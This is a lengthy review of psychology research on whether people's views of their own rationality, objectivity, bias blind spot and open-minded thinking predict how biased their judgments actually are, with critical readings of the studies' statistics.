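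So among people who seek status to the same degree, moralising rationality has little relation to sharing hostile news. This is consistent with status-seekers adopting the language of reason, but also with people who feel strongly about reason getting drawn into political arguments and beginning to want to win them. A third trait, such as a strong interest in politics, could produce both status-seeking and the moralising of rationality. The paper's title says that moralising rationality "can stimulate" sharing, but surveys taken at a single time cannot establish that causal claim.

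The grandstanding questionnaire also overlaps somewhat with the outcome. People who admit to sharing political beliefs to make opponents feel bad have more or less said that they would share a hostile headline. Marie and Petersen got similar results using only the items about winning admiration, which partly answers this objection, but wanting to be admired for one's political beliefs is also a reason to post about them.

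They do not think every moraliser is after status. Someone with little interest in dominating others could moralise rationality because they strongly want to get things right, and Marie hopes status matters less among scientists. The participants were all partisans in a country whose two parties dislike each other intensely, so the relationship might be weaker elsewhere.

Intellectual humility predicted better behaviour. The second and third surveys measured it with a 22-item questionnaire that included statements about being willing to change one's mind and to listen to people one disagrees with. People who scored higher were less willing to share attacks on the other party, whether false (−0.16 and −0.12) or true (−0.13 and −0.11), but no less willing to share neutral news. They were clearly less likely to believe false attacks on the other party, and only very slightly less likely to believe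 true ones. Higher humility was therefore associated with being better at telling true attacks from false ones, an association that was barely present for moralised rationality.

People who moralised rationality more tended to score lower on humility, with correlations of −0.10 in the second survey and −0.23 in the third. They also did no better on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.02. For someone choosing between candidates, "I might be wrong" seems to be a better sign of good judgment than "people who ignore evidence are doing wrong". However, both are self-reports, and whether humble people are less prone to myside bias needs separate evidence.

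### Feeling objective

A person can also claim to be rational without moralising about it, by believing that their judgments follow the facts. In experiments published in 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man or a woman for a stereotypically male job, such as police chief. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever qualifications the man had. Those who shifted their criteria this way also believed they were more objective.

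That was only a correlation. In "*I think it, therefore it's true*" (2007), Uhlmann and Cohen tried to show that feeling objective causes discrimination. They had some participants answer a few questions about their own objectivity before assessing a job applicant. Most people answer that they are objective, so the questions remind them that they see themselves that way. These participants discriminated more against women. The effect was concentrated among people who already held stereotypes about women and, in another experiment, among people the researchers had subtly exposed to stereotypical ideas beforehand.

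Uhlmann and Cohen explain this by what people infer from their own objectivity. People who have just affirmed that they judge by the facts tend to assume that whatever comes to mind is also based on facts. If they think a woman would struggle to run a factory, they take that thought as an observation about the applicant and act on it. On this account, feeling objective should make people trust their first thoughts, which would lead them to discriminate when those thoughts are prejudiced, but not otherwise. The pattern among people with stereotypes fits this prediction.

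Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014), in *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, tested the idea on a different prejudice with 1,590 volunteers from a research website. Participants assessed a male applicant for marketing manager at a trendy company. His record was the same for everyone, but some were told he was 31 and others that he was 54. They rated his prospects, his fit and whether the company should hire him, each from 1 to 6. Beforehand, one group rated their agreement with five statements such as "My decision making is rational and objective", and a second group did the same for statements such as "My decision making can be influenced by my personal biases", which the researchers had intended to make people more careful. A control group answered one of the two questionnaires after assessing the applicant.

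| Questions before the hiring decision | Average rating at age 31 | Average rating at age 54 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.07 | −0.07 |
| About being objective | 4.23 | 3.95 | 0.28 |
| About being biased | 4.18 | 3.97 | 0.21 |

The control group treated the two applicants about equally, while both other groups preferred the younger man. The effect is modest, with the interaction between questionnaire and age explaining about 0.6% of the variation in ratings. The paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for this interaction, but the test statistic implies about 0.009, which is still well below the usual threshold.

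Oddly, questions about bias had the same effect as questions about objectivity. Lindner and colleagues suggest that both reinforced people's sense of being objective. Of those who saw the objectivity statements, 96% agreed at least slightly on average, whereas only 47% of those who saw the bias statements agreed that they might be biased, even though the researchers had worded these statements mildly. This fits the bias blind spot, and rejecting a suggestion of bias may work much like claiming objectivity. But nearly half of the group did admit to some bias. A simpler possibility is that answering any questions about one's own judgment changes it. The experiment cannot rule this out, because no group answered questions about something unrelated before the hiring decision.

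People who answered the objectivity questions before the decision also rated themselves no more objective than people who answered them afterwards. This is consistent with Uhlmann and Cohen's account, which only requires the questions to bring an existing belief to mind, but it means the evidence for a heightened sense of objectivity is indirect.

Another attempt to reproduce the 2007 results failed. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions*, which began in a psychology course at Hiroshima University, repeated the second of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments with male students in Japan and found no significant effects, even among those with stereotyped beliefs. This failure is not decisive, because the students may have differed from the original participants in their stereotypes or in how seriously they took the task.

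The experiment that exposed people to stereotypical ideas is also doubtful because it relied on word priming, in which people handle words related to an idea and the idea then supposedly influences their behaviour without their noticing. Uhlmann and Cohen supported the method by citing a famous experiment in which people walked more slowly after seeing words associated with old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that large preregistered studies have since failed to reproduce such effects and that the method's proponents have largely abandoned it. The objectivity questionnaire works differently, because participants know what they are being asked, and Lindner and colleagues found that it had an effect in a large sample. It is therefore plausible that affirming one's objectivity can increase discrimination, but the evidence comes mainly from one sizeable experiment whose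 results have another possible explanation.

Even if the claim is right, it concerns a state of mind that a questionnaire can bring on within minutes. These experiments do not show that people who habitually think of themselves as objective discriminate more than people who don't. With 96% agreement, the questions could hardly separate the two groups. The experiments apply more directly to procedure, where having an interview panel begin by affirming its own impartiality may not help and could do harm.

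Reminding people of the law did not help much either. Half of Lindner and colleagues' participants read that hiring managers must obey laws against discrimination, including age discrimination. They rated applicants of both ages slightly higher than the other participants did, but their preference for the younger man was just as large. Yet they reported giving more weight to expertise and less to age than the others did.

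## Do people who think they are less biased than others judge better?

People who consider themselves objective usually think they are more objective than others. Pronin, Lin and Ross named this tendency in *The bias blind spot* (2002). Their participants read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and on average rated themselves as less prone to them than the average American. In another study, participants compared themselves with their peers on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, then read that people tend to overrate themselves. Most of those who had rated themselves favourably said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

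These studies were small, with 24 to 91 participants each. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated two of them with 969 people in total, mostly American online workers and some students in Hong Kong. They registered their plans in advance and found a blind spot in line with the original. On average, participants rated themselves about one standard deviation less prone to bias than other people.

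### Why people might miss their own biases

One proposed cause is the introspection illusion, the tendency to trust introspection too much. Suppose a teacher gives a favourite pupil's essay a high mark. When she asks herself why, she remembers thinking about the argument and the prose, but not about liking the pupil, so she concludes that she marked fairly. But many biases leave little trace in conscious thought, so she was unlikely to find one this way. A colleague can only judge her by her behaviour, and if her favourites keep getting high marks, he concludes that she is biased.

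The other proposed cause is naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is. The teacher sees the essay's excellence as a fact, which makes her more confident in her judgment and more likely to suspect that anyone who disagrees has missed something or has an ulterior motive.

Pronin and colleagues tested the introspection account by also asking about three personal shortcomings, including procrastination and fear of public speaking. People usually know when they dread giving a speech, so they should be less inclined to think that only others have the problem. The original study detected no gap between self and others for these shortcomings. Chandrashekar and colleagues found a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, clearly smaller than the gap for biases.

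Vanity, a simpler explanation, doesn't seem to fully account for the blind spot. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, asked 156 people how good they were, compared with others, at two easy activities (using a computer mouse, and copying and pasting text) and two hard ones (programming and juggling). Compared with other participants, people with large blind spots rated themselves slightly higher on the easy activities but slightly *lower* on the hard ones, whereas vanity should have led them to rate themselves highly on both. This pattern fits people who consider their own ability but forget that nearly everyone can use a mouse and hardly anyone can juggle. Vanity may still contribute, because in a separate sample people with larger blind spots were more likely to claim familiarity with things on lists that included invented ones (*r* = 0.25).

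### How to score a blind spot

Scopelliti and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure how large each person's blind spot is. It describes 14 biases, mostly avoiding loaded words such as "bias" and "error". For each one, respondents rate how much they show the tendency and how much the average American does, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The score is the second rating minus the first, averaged over the 14 items. Here is how it would work for someone who answered only three:

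| Tendency | Average American | Self | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing things because others do | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Judging attractive people too favourably | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Avoiding bad news | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 1 |

This person admits to avoiding bad news more than most, but still has a blind-spot score of 1.

The blind-spot questionnaire ranks people consistently. Its internal consistency was 0.86, and when 83 people retook it eight days later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.80. It is more reliable than most of the bias tasks described earlier, so if blind-spot scores fail to predict bias, an unreliable questionnaire is probably not the reason.

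Among 661 American online workers, the average score was 1.48. About 85% scored significantly above zero, by the lenient threshold Scopelliti and colleagues used (p < 0.10). Only one person reliably rated themselves as more biased than the average American. If these workers were typical Americans, roughly a third of them or more must have been wrong. The others may have been right, so the useful question is whether the people who claim the biggest advantage have one.

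### Blind-spot scores and actual bias

People with high blind-spot scores should do better on tests of judgment if people know how biased they are, and worse if the least competent people are also the least aware of their incompetence. Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people a six-part test of decision-making competence, which included resisting framing effects, ignoring money already spent, and recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge. Correlations with the blind spot ranged from 0.02 to 0.14 and averaged 0.08, and none was distinguishable from zero.

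With only 100 people, a correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value between about −0.12 and 0.27. Some parts of the competence test were also unreliable, which would weaken any correlation. The study therefore makes a strong relationship unlikely, but a weak one could exist in either direction. Among 101 other participants, those with larger blind spots did somewhat worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test (*r* = −0.23).

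The correlation with openness to experience was larger, at 0.33. People who score high on this self-reported personality trait tend to describe themselves as curious and receptive to ideas, and they claimed a *greater* advantage over others. Scopelliti and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that open people may be more able, know it and report it accurately.

West, Meserve and Stanovich had already looked for such a link in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (2012). They asked about reasoning errors such as anchoring, whereas most of Scopelliti and colleagues' items concern social judgments and self-interest. People had larger blind spots if they reported higher scores on the SAT (an American college entrance exam), did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, said they enjoyed thinking hard, or endorsed actively open-minded thinking (AOT).

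West and colleagues also had participants do tasks that measured several of the biases. Neither the overall blind spot nor the blind spot for a particular bias predicted much about performance. For example, people who thought they were less prone to anchoring than others were not reliably more or less anchored than people who admitted to the problem. An employer who preferred candidates with small blind spots would be choosing modest people, with no evidence that their judgment was better.

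West and colleagues state that most biases are less common among people with higher cognitive ability. The New Yorker covered their research under the headline "Why smart people are stupid", and a comment in the LessWrong discussion *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* objects that they did not find that clever people are more biased. Able people also tend to claim a bigger advantage over others in avoiding bias, but the people who claim the biggest advantage are not reliably the least biased.

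The evidence on ability was still inconsistent, and participants had reported their SAT scores from memory. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) gave a reasoning test to 653 people in one experiment and 404 in another. Higher scorers tended to have larger blind spots (*r* = 0.20 in both experiments), as did people who more strongly endorsed actively open-minded thinking (*r* = 0.16 and 0.19).

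But these matching correlations came from different ratings. In the first experiment, able people rated *themselves* as less biased than other participants rated themselves, and their ratings of the average person were no different. In the second, they rated the *average person* as more biased than other participants did, and their ratings of themselves were no different. The blind-spot score is the difference between the two ratings, so it cannot distinguish a high opinion of oneself from a low opinion of others. Mandel and colleagues recommend analysing the two ratings separately.

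In the second experiment, participants also did a task for each of six biases. People with a larger blind spot for a bias showed less of that bias only for the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality colour one's judgment of others (p = 0.021). With six tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 12% of the time. More able people were less prone to three of the biases (anchoring, belief bias and judging decisions by their outcomes), but this did not explain why they had larger blind spots. Mandel and colleagues therefore reject the idea that people with large blind spots are simply less biased and know it.

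Their test could have missed a weak relationship because each participant answered only one item per bias. But two research groups have now compared people's blind spots for particular biases with their performance on tests of those biases, and neither found much connection.

### Does the wording create the blind spot?

Mandel and colleagues also considered whether the blind spot might come from the way researchers ask about it. A typical item begins by telling participants that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people. This gives participants good reason to say that the average person shows the tendency, but less reason to say that they do themselves, since they may be exceptions. On this account, their answers reflect trust in the researcher rather than a failure of self-knowledge.

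Two results fit this explanation. In the two experiments, 74% and 78% of participants rated the average person above the midpoint of the scale, while 50% and 62% rated themselves that high. Self-ratings also varied more between participants than ratings of the average person did, as expected if the description constrains what people say about others more than what they say about themselves.

However, neither result is strong evidence for it. The first does little more than restate the blind spot. The second would be true under almost any explanation, because participants all rated the same average person but each rated a different self. A better test would change the description, for example by telling some participants that most people resist the bias, and check whether the blind spot shrinks.

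A finding from the original 2002 paper is more persuasive. Some participants rated themselves, the average American and one of their parents. They rated their parent about as biased as themselves, except on one item where they rated the parent less biased. Nobody had told them anything about their parents in particular. The wording explanation predicts these ratings, although people may also be generous to their parents for other reasons.

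The size of the blind spot also seems to depend on whom people compare themselves with. Mandel and colleagues' first experiment used Scopelliti and colleagues' items but asked about "the average survey respondent" instead of the average American. The gap was 0.53 points, compared with 1.48 in the earlier study. The samples came from different survey companies, so the change of wording may not explain the difference. But anyone using such a questionnaire to compare candidates would have to worry about whom each candidate had in mind.

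The same research gave the introspection illusion only limited support. Pronin and Kugler reported in 2007 that people rely more on introspection when judging themselves and more on how people generally behave when judging others. Mandel and colleagues' participants said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin for themselves. How much they favoured introspection for themselves explained only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots. However, the test required participants to introspect about how much they had introspected, which they might do poorly if the theory is right.

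### Taking advice and learning from training

People with large blind spots might judge no worse on their own but be harder to correct. Scopelliti and colleagues tested this by showing 178 people pictures of 30 household objects, such as a dustbin and a doll's house, along with their dimensions. Participants guessed each object's weight, saw what they believed was another participant's guess, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how much weight they gave the advice:

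weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

People with larger blind spots gave less weight to advice. Someone who guesses 10 pounds, sees a guess of 20 and settles on 12 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. People one standard deviation above the average blind spot gave it a weight of 0.16 on average, compared with 0.22 for people one standard deviation below. People with larger blind spots were also more likely to ignore the advice completely.

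The difference is small, and both groups mostly stuck to their first guess. The analysis measured how far people moved towards the advice but did not check whether their final guesses were closer to the truth. Combining one's own estimate with someone else's usually improves accuracy, and the advice was the average of two earlier participants' estimates, so people who ignored it probably did a little worse. But in some jobs, such as auditing, an organisation may want people who are slow to adopt someone else's number.

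Scopelliti and colleagues' last study looked at training people to avoid the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their situation. For example, someone making this error might decide that a woman who trembles before her first bungee jump must be an anxious person. The researchers randomly assigned 297 people to read either a short explanation of the error and how to avoid it, or an article about trust. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to bring out the error.

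The training reduced errors on average, but its effect was detectable only among people with blind-spot scores below 2.55. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot may be a barrier to reducing bias. However, the coefficients they published imply the following numbers of errors, which suggest a different interpretation:

| Blind-spot score | Errors without training | Errors with training |
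|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

(The paper says that the blind-spot scores in this analysis are centred on their average. The coefficients seem to match the overall average of 4.17 errors only if the scores are not centred, so the table assumes that. Centring would change the middle column but not the pattern.)

People with large blind spots gained less from the training because they made fewer errors without it. After the training, everyone made about the same number of errors. People with large blind spots may well have taken less notice of the training, since they should still have made fewer errors than the others if it had been equally effective for everyone.

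The middle column also shows that, among people without training, those who thought themselves less biased than others *were* less biased, a relationship unlikely to be due to chance (p of about 0.001). This is one bias in one study, and the 14-item questionnaire includes a version of the same error. But the nine questions measured the bias much more reliably than the single items in Mandel and colleagues' experiment. Blind-spot scores may therefore contain a little information about some biases that short tests usually miss.

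Training can also shrink people's blind spots. Scopelliti and colleagues mention a related programme that put people in situations where they could show the blind spot, then gave them critical feedback. It reduced blind spots by as much as 39%. A smaller score means that people's ratings of themselves have moved closer to their ratings of others. They may have learned something about their own judgment, or just that modest answers are the right ones to give. If Mandel and colleagues are right about the wording, the training may be reducing a blind spot that hardly exists outside the questionnaire.

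### Reports on a judgment just made

In all of these questionnaires, people describe what they are like in general. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) asked people about judgments they had just made. Across two studies, 727 participants did a series of tasks that each induced one of 11 well-known biases, including anchoring and the halo effect, then reported whether and how they thought the bias had influenced them. Across the tasks, these reports had correlations of 0.3 to 0.45 with the actual influence, and many participants were almost perfectly accurate.

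That relationship is moderate (9% to 20% shared variance) but much stronger than most of the correlations in this section. It also contradicts the common assumption that people cannot access their own biases. *Introspecting visual biases* (Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips, 2026) even reports that people successfully introspected three classic biases in visual perception, where researchers have generally thought introspection impossible.

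A report on one's last judgment might be informative when a general self-ranking is not, most obviously because the last judgment is easier to remember. The encyclopaedia article *Introspection illusion* reports that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose work in the 1970s did much to establish doubts about introspection, thought it would be more accurate for recent events and for influences that stood out. Someone who has just guessed the height of a tower after seeing a large number can remember the number, their first thought and the guess. To say how prone they are to anchoring in general, they would have to remember hundreds of guesses, most of which they made without noticing an anchor.

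They would also need to know how those guesses turned out, and people rarely find out. In *Change my mind*, a Scimex news release on teaching students about bias, Ms Swaryandini argues that people tend to remember only the times they were correct, and that proper feedback could make them more accurate.

To rank themselves accurately, people also need to know how biased others are. Suppose Anna rates her proneness to anchoring as 3 out of 7, Ben rates his as 5, and both are right. Anna thinks the average person is a 3, while Ben thinks the average person is a 7. Anna's blind-spot score is then 0 and Ben's is 2. Ben is more biased than Anna but claims a bigger advantage over others, because they disagree about the average person. Asking people to report on their last judgment avoids this problem.

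Finally, ranking people by how biased they are overall may not mean much, because different biases correlate only weakly with one another, as the first section explained. Someone who resists anchoring may be prone to framing. Yet people who think they are less prone than others to one bias tend to think the same about the rest. The 14 items on Scopelliti and colleagues' blind spot questionnaire correlate at 0.30 on average, and a single factor describes them well. People are probably answering from a general view of themselves as sensible or objective, which would explain why their answers are so consistent and predict so little.

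Whether people's ratings of their own bias predict their judgment may depend a lot on what they are asked. In Mandel and colleagues' second experiment, participants did six bias tasks and rated their proneness to the same six biases in a single session of about 23 minutes. But they rated their general tendencies, and nobody asked them whether, for example, the number in the anchoring task had affected their answer.

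Measurement could still explain part of the difference between the two sets of results, because Morris and colleagues pooled 11 tasks, which reduces noise, while Mandel and colleagues tested each bias with one item. The correlation could also mean that people know they are more easily swayed than others, or only that they know some tasks are more misleading than others. Only the first kind of knowledge would help an employer tell candidates apart, and the one-page abstract in which Morris and colleagues published their results does not distinguish between the two. People could also be inferring the influence from what they know about psychology, without observing it in themselves. That matters for theories of consciousness but less for prediction, since an accurate inference is as useful as an accurate observation.

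*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, presents a way to score such reports for everyday decisions, like which home to rent. Participants make a series of choices and then say how they made them. The researchers use computer models to infer from the choices which process each person followed, then compare it with what that person said to produce an individual score.

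A recent self-report is not necessarily accurate. In Jettinghoff's second incarceration study, people who rated themselves as more rational straight after the task were no less biased. But they were rating their thinking overall, whereas Morris and colleagues asked about the influence of a particular bias. "Did that number affect your estimate?" is easier to answer than "Were you rational?", and admitting that a number swayed you is less embarrassing than admitting you were irrational. Jettinghoff's topic was also more heated, which may have mattered as much as the wording. Researchers could test this by asking the same people both questions after the same task.

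Accurately reporting a bias does not make the judgment less biased. Someone who correctly says that an anchor pulled their estimate upwards has still given too high an estimate, though they or a colleague can now adjust it. Morris and colleagues' participants also had little reason to hide what they noticed, whereas applicants for a job that demands impartiality would have good reason to say that the anchor had no effect on them.

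## Do people who endorse open-minded thinking do better on tests of bias?

On most standard tests of bias, people who score high on endorsement of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) do somewhat better than people who score low, and part of the difference remains when researchers take ability into account. People who endorse AOT also tend to think they are less biased than others but, as the previous section noted, that belief predicts very little.

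### From standards for thinking to a questionnaire

The psychologist Jonathan Baron introduced actively open-minded thinking (AOT) in 1985 as a set of standards for good thinking on any subject. People who meet these standards look for weaknesses as well as strengths in their favoured answer, and are no more confident than the evidence allows. Baron and Streicher's *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking* describes accepting myside bias and being intolerant of uncertainty as two ways of rejecting the standards.

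Keith Stanovich and Richard West turned the idea into a widely used questionnaire in 1997. It combined new items, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", with others from existing scales of dogmatism and openness (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023, *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*). By 2007 it had grown to 41 items. The researchers later cut it to 30 for the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), a battery of 20 tests, and Stanovich and Toplak now recommend a 13-item version. Respondents rate each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly). The researchers reverse the ratings for items that oppose open-mindedness, so someone who rates the item about weakness 2 gets 5 points for it.

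Other researchers have made short versions, which are not interchangeable. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman (2017), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking*, analysed the answers of 2,735 Finnish volunteers to the 41 items and found four dimensions. Some concerned attitudes to knowledge and others concerned attitudes to people, such as hating those who stand for the wrong things. Their 17-item version correlated with the full scale at 0.91, but a popular 7-item version did so at only 0.60.

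Baron's 11-item scale includes the item "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong." It covers only beliefs about good thinking because, according to UBC Sauder, Baron designed it to show that people's standards for thinking are linked to how they actually think. If it also measured how people think, scores on the scale would be related to their thinking by definition.

Most people approve of open-minded thinking. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, gave an 8-item scale to 375 American online workers. The average score was 70 out of 100, and only 19% scored at or below the midpoint.

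People's general opinion of open-minded thinking may not match what they recommend in particular cases. Baron and Streicher ran four surveys of 108 to 166 people each, about situations ranging from a scientist looking for the cause of a disease to someone buying a birthday present. People who thought one should look for the drawbacks of a favoured option in some situations tended to think so in others too. But AOT scores predicted these answers inconsistently. In the first survey, they predicted answers worst for the situations where people saw the least need to look for drawbacks, and in the second this pattern almost reversed.

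A higher score for open-minded thinking is not always better. Stanovich and Toplak point out that someone who reflected as much as possible might never reach a decision. They think most thinking styles help up to a point and then do harm, but scores keep rising with stronger agreement.

### Scores on standard bias tasks

When Stanovich and his colleagues developed the CART, the 30-item AOT scale correlated with all 20 of its tests, which range from probabilistic reasoning to avoiding overconfidence. The scale still predicted performance on 17 of them after they controlled for cognitive ability. Stanovich and Toplak call it "startling" that a questionnaire can do this, and list similar results from many laboratories.

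Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, gave ten bias tasks to 253 students and seven of them to 210 adults from the wider community. The table shows how scores on each task correlated with AOT and with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), the set of problems with tempting wrong answers. Positive numbers mean that people who scored higher on AOT or the CRT were less biased.

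| Error | AOT, students | CRT, students | AOT, adults | CRT, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Ignoring how common something is | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Preferring a vivid case to statistics | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Testing a rule with the wrong cases | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Framing of a description | 0.13 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.21 |
| Judging a decision by its outcome | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
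| Persisting because of money already spent | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Judging frequency by what comes to mind | 0.22 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Expecting a run of luck to reverse | 0.11 | −0.04 | – | – |
| Framing of a risky choice | 0.13 | −0.05 | – | – |
| Factor common to the tasks | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The correlations between AOT and single tasks are weak, averaging 0.18 among the students and 0.23 among the adults, partly because the task scores are noisy. The students' scores for framing of a risky choice, for example, had an internal consistency of only 0.24. The tasks also had little in common, with a single factor explaining 12% of the variation in the students' scores and 22% in the adults'. Even so, AOT correlated more strongly with this factor than with single tasks, at 0.40 among the students and 0.43 among the adults. At that strength, just under two-thirds of the people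 in the top half on AOT would also be in the top half on the factor, compared with half by chance.

Cognitive ability could explain some of this. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people and found that the ability common to some rationality tests correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence. If people with higher ability also endorse open-mindedness more, AOT would predict less bias even if it had no effect of its own.

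In Erceg and colleagues' student sample, actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlated only weakly with fluid intelligence, numeracy and the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), at 0.16 to 0.18. Their figures imply that holding all three constant would reduce AOT's correlation with the common factor from 0.40 to about 0.35. In the adult sample, AOT correlated more strongly with the CRT (0.42), and holding CRT scores constant would reduce AOT's correlation with the common factor from 0.43 to about 0.25.

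These adjustments probably don't fully account for ability, because ability tests are also noisy. Erceg and colleagues therefore reanalyzed the students' results in a way that allowed for unreliable measures. Numerical ability, which they measured with the CRT, and AOT together explained 61% of the variance in the common factor. They attributed 47 percentage points of this to numerical ability and 14 to AOT, while fluid intelligence added practically nothing.

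*Open-minded and reflective thinking predicts reasoning and meta-reasoning* (2024), a study from Flinders University in Australia, reports that actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicted accuracy on ratio-bias problems better than cognitive reflection did, with numeracy and cognitive ability controlled. Ratio bias is the tendency to judge a chance by the number of winning cases instead of the proportion. In a typical problem, people choose between a bowl in which 1 ball in 10 wins and one in which 9 in 100 win. The second bowl has more winning balls but worse odds. AOT also predicted how sensitive people were to the conflict between the tempting answer and the right one, while cognitive reflection did not.

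AOT was also the better predictor of whether people could tell their good answers from their bad ones. In Double's research, people who rated themselves as good at this were no better at it than others, and sometimes worse. Agreeing that people should doubt their conclusions may therefore predict this skill better than claiming to have it. But the Flinders study used only one kind of problem.

### A questionnaire or a reasoning test?

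The group that developed the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) had compared measures of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and cognitive reflection (the Cognitive Reflection Test, or CRT) several years earlier. They gave 346 students both measures, along with 15 problems on common biases and five arguments that tested for belief bias. The CRT had the highest correlation with the combined score on the problems and arguments, at 0.49, followed by a test of vocabulary and visual reasoning, at 0.41. AOT had a lower correlation than either. The CRT still improved predictions of the combined score after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability and thinking styles.

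They thought the CRT succeeded partly because it measures performance. People answering one AOT item say whether they think quick decisions are a sign of wisdom. The bat-and-ball problem tests whether people who think of ten cents then check that answer. Someone can sincerely disapprove of hasty decisions and still write down ten cents because they don't realize they are being hasty. The CRT detects this lapse, which a questionnaire about standards cannot do.

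The CRT also has an advantage that has little to do with everyday judgment, because it closely resembles the tests it predicts. Both consist of short puzzles, often with a tempting wrong answer, so people who are good at puzzles or try harder that day would score better on both.

It is also unclear whether the CRT measures reflection. Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, found that largely the same traits explained performance on the CRT and on an ordinary numeracy test, which has no tempting wrong answers. In related research, 83 students answered CRT-style problems twice, first under severe time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots, and then at leisure. They got 40% right the first time and 66% the second. Hardly anyone changed a right answer to a wrong one, so students had already given about three-fifths of the eventual right answers before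 they had much chance to reflect.

The CRT's lead over AOT may therefore be due in large part to numerical skill, which many bias tasks require. In Erceg and colleagues' student sample, AOT correlated more strongly than the CRT with performance on six of the ten tasks. An organisation wanting to predict performance on such tasks would do best to use both measures, since neither makes the other redundant.

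Erceg and colleagues also tried a compromise between a questionnaire and a performance test, asking the adults what they would do in three situations at work. In one, a new personnel manager likes a colleague's proposal to pay staff by performance. The manager can introduce it at once, consult the colleague who supports it, read what experts say in its favour, or look for the best arguments against it. The last answer earns the most points. Scores correlated at 0.25 with the AOT questionnaire and at 0.31 with the factor common to the bias tasks. With only three situations, the test was very unreliable (internal consistency of 0.23), so a longer one might do better. But this kind of test still records what people say they would do, and the best answer is fairly easy to guess.

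### When the questions overlap with the outcome

Researchers also use AOT scales to predict what people believe about religion, politics and science. This creates a problem that Stanovich and Toplak call questionnaire contamination, in which items on the scale partly measure the outcome they are supposed to predict.

The problem came mainly from nine items the group added in 1999 about holding on to beliefs or revising them. One such item is "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." Stanovich and Toplak suspect that a religious person reading this thinks of faith in God, while a secular person thinks of something trivial, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter. Both might readily change their minds about delis but refuse to do so about their deepest convictions, yet the secular person would score higher.

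In the group's studies, actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlated with religiosity at between −0.25 and −0.40. Other researchers reported correlations from −0.58 to −0.70, using scales of seven or eight items. At least half of those items were about revising beliefs, compared with 24% to 30% in the longer scales. Correcting for measurement error would make the exaggeration worse. If a short scale has a reliability of 0.60 and a religiosity measure has a reliability of 0.90, a correlation of −0.67 becomes −0.91, and psychologists would be telling the public that being religious and being closed-minded are almost the same thing.

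Stanovich and Toplak report that when Pennycook and colleagues replaced "beliefs" with "opinions", the correlation with religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20. The recommended 13-item scale makes a similar substitution and leaves out items from an older openness scale, including one about looking to religious authorities for moral decisions. The older scale had no matching item about secular authorities, so a person who deferred to a university bioethicist would not have lost points. Stanovich and Toplak admit that everyone who wrote the belief items was secular, and that they would have noticed the problem sooner if the correlation had gone the other way.

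The correction hardly affects the results for bias tasks, because problems about sunk costs or framing don't involve faith. The relationship with superstition also holds. In the CART data, items that did not mention revising beliefs predicted superstition and belief in conspiracy theories as well as items that did.

### Conspiracies and contested claims

Liberals score higher than conservatives on AOT scales even without the problematic items. If the scales only measured liberalism, high scorers should accept the same dubious claims that liberals do. Stanovich and Toplak tested this in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, using the 13-item scale with about 680 people. They also measured how well each person could tell real conspiracies from baseless ones, all of them long investigated.

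AOT correlated at 0.36 with this ability, compared with 0.21 for liberal ideology. Attitudes of trust or suspicion involved a trade-off:

| Trait | Belief in false conspiracies | Belief in true conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| AOT | −0.38 | 0.04 |
| Liberal ideology | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Anti-establishment attitudes | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Belief in hidden forces behind events | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Uncritical trust in government claims | −0.12 | −0.35 |

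Suspicious people believed in more conspiracies, both true and false, and people who trusted the government believed in fewer of both. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) believed in fewer false conspiracies but about as many true ones as other people did.

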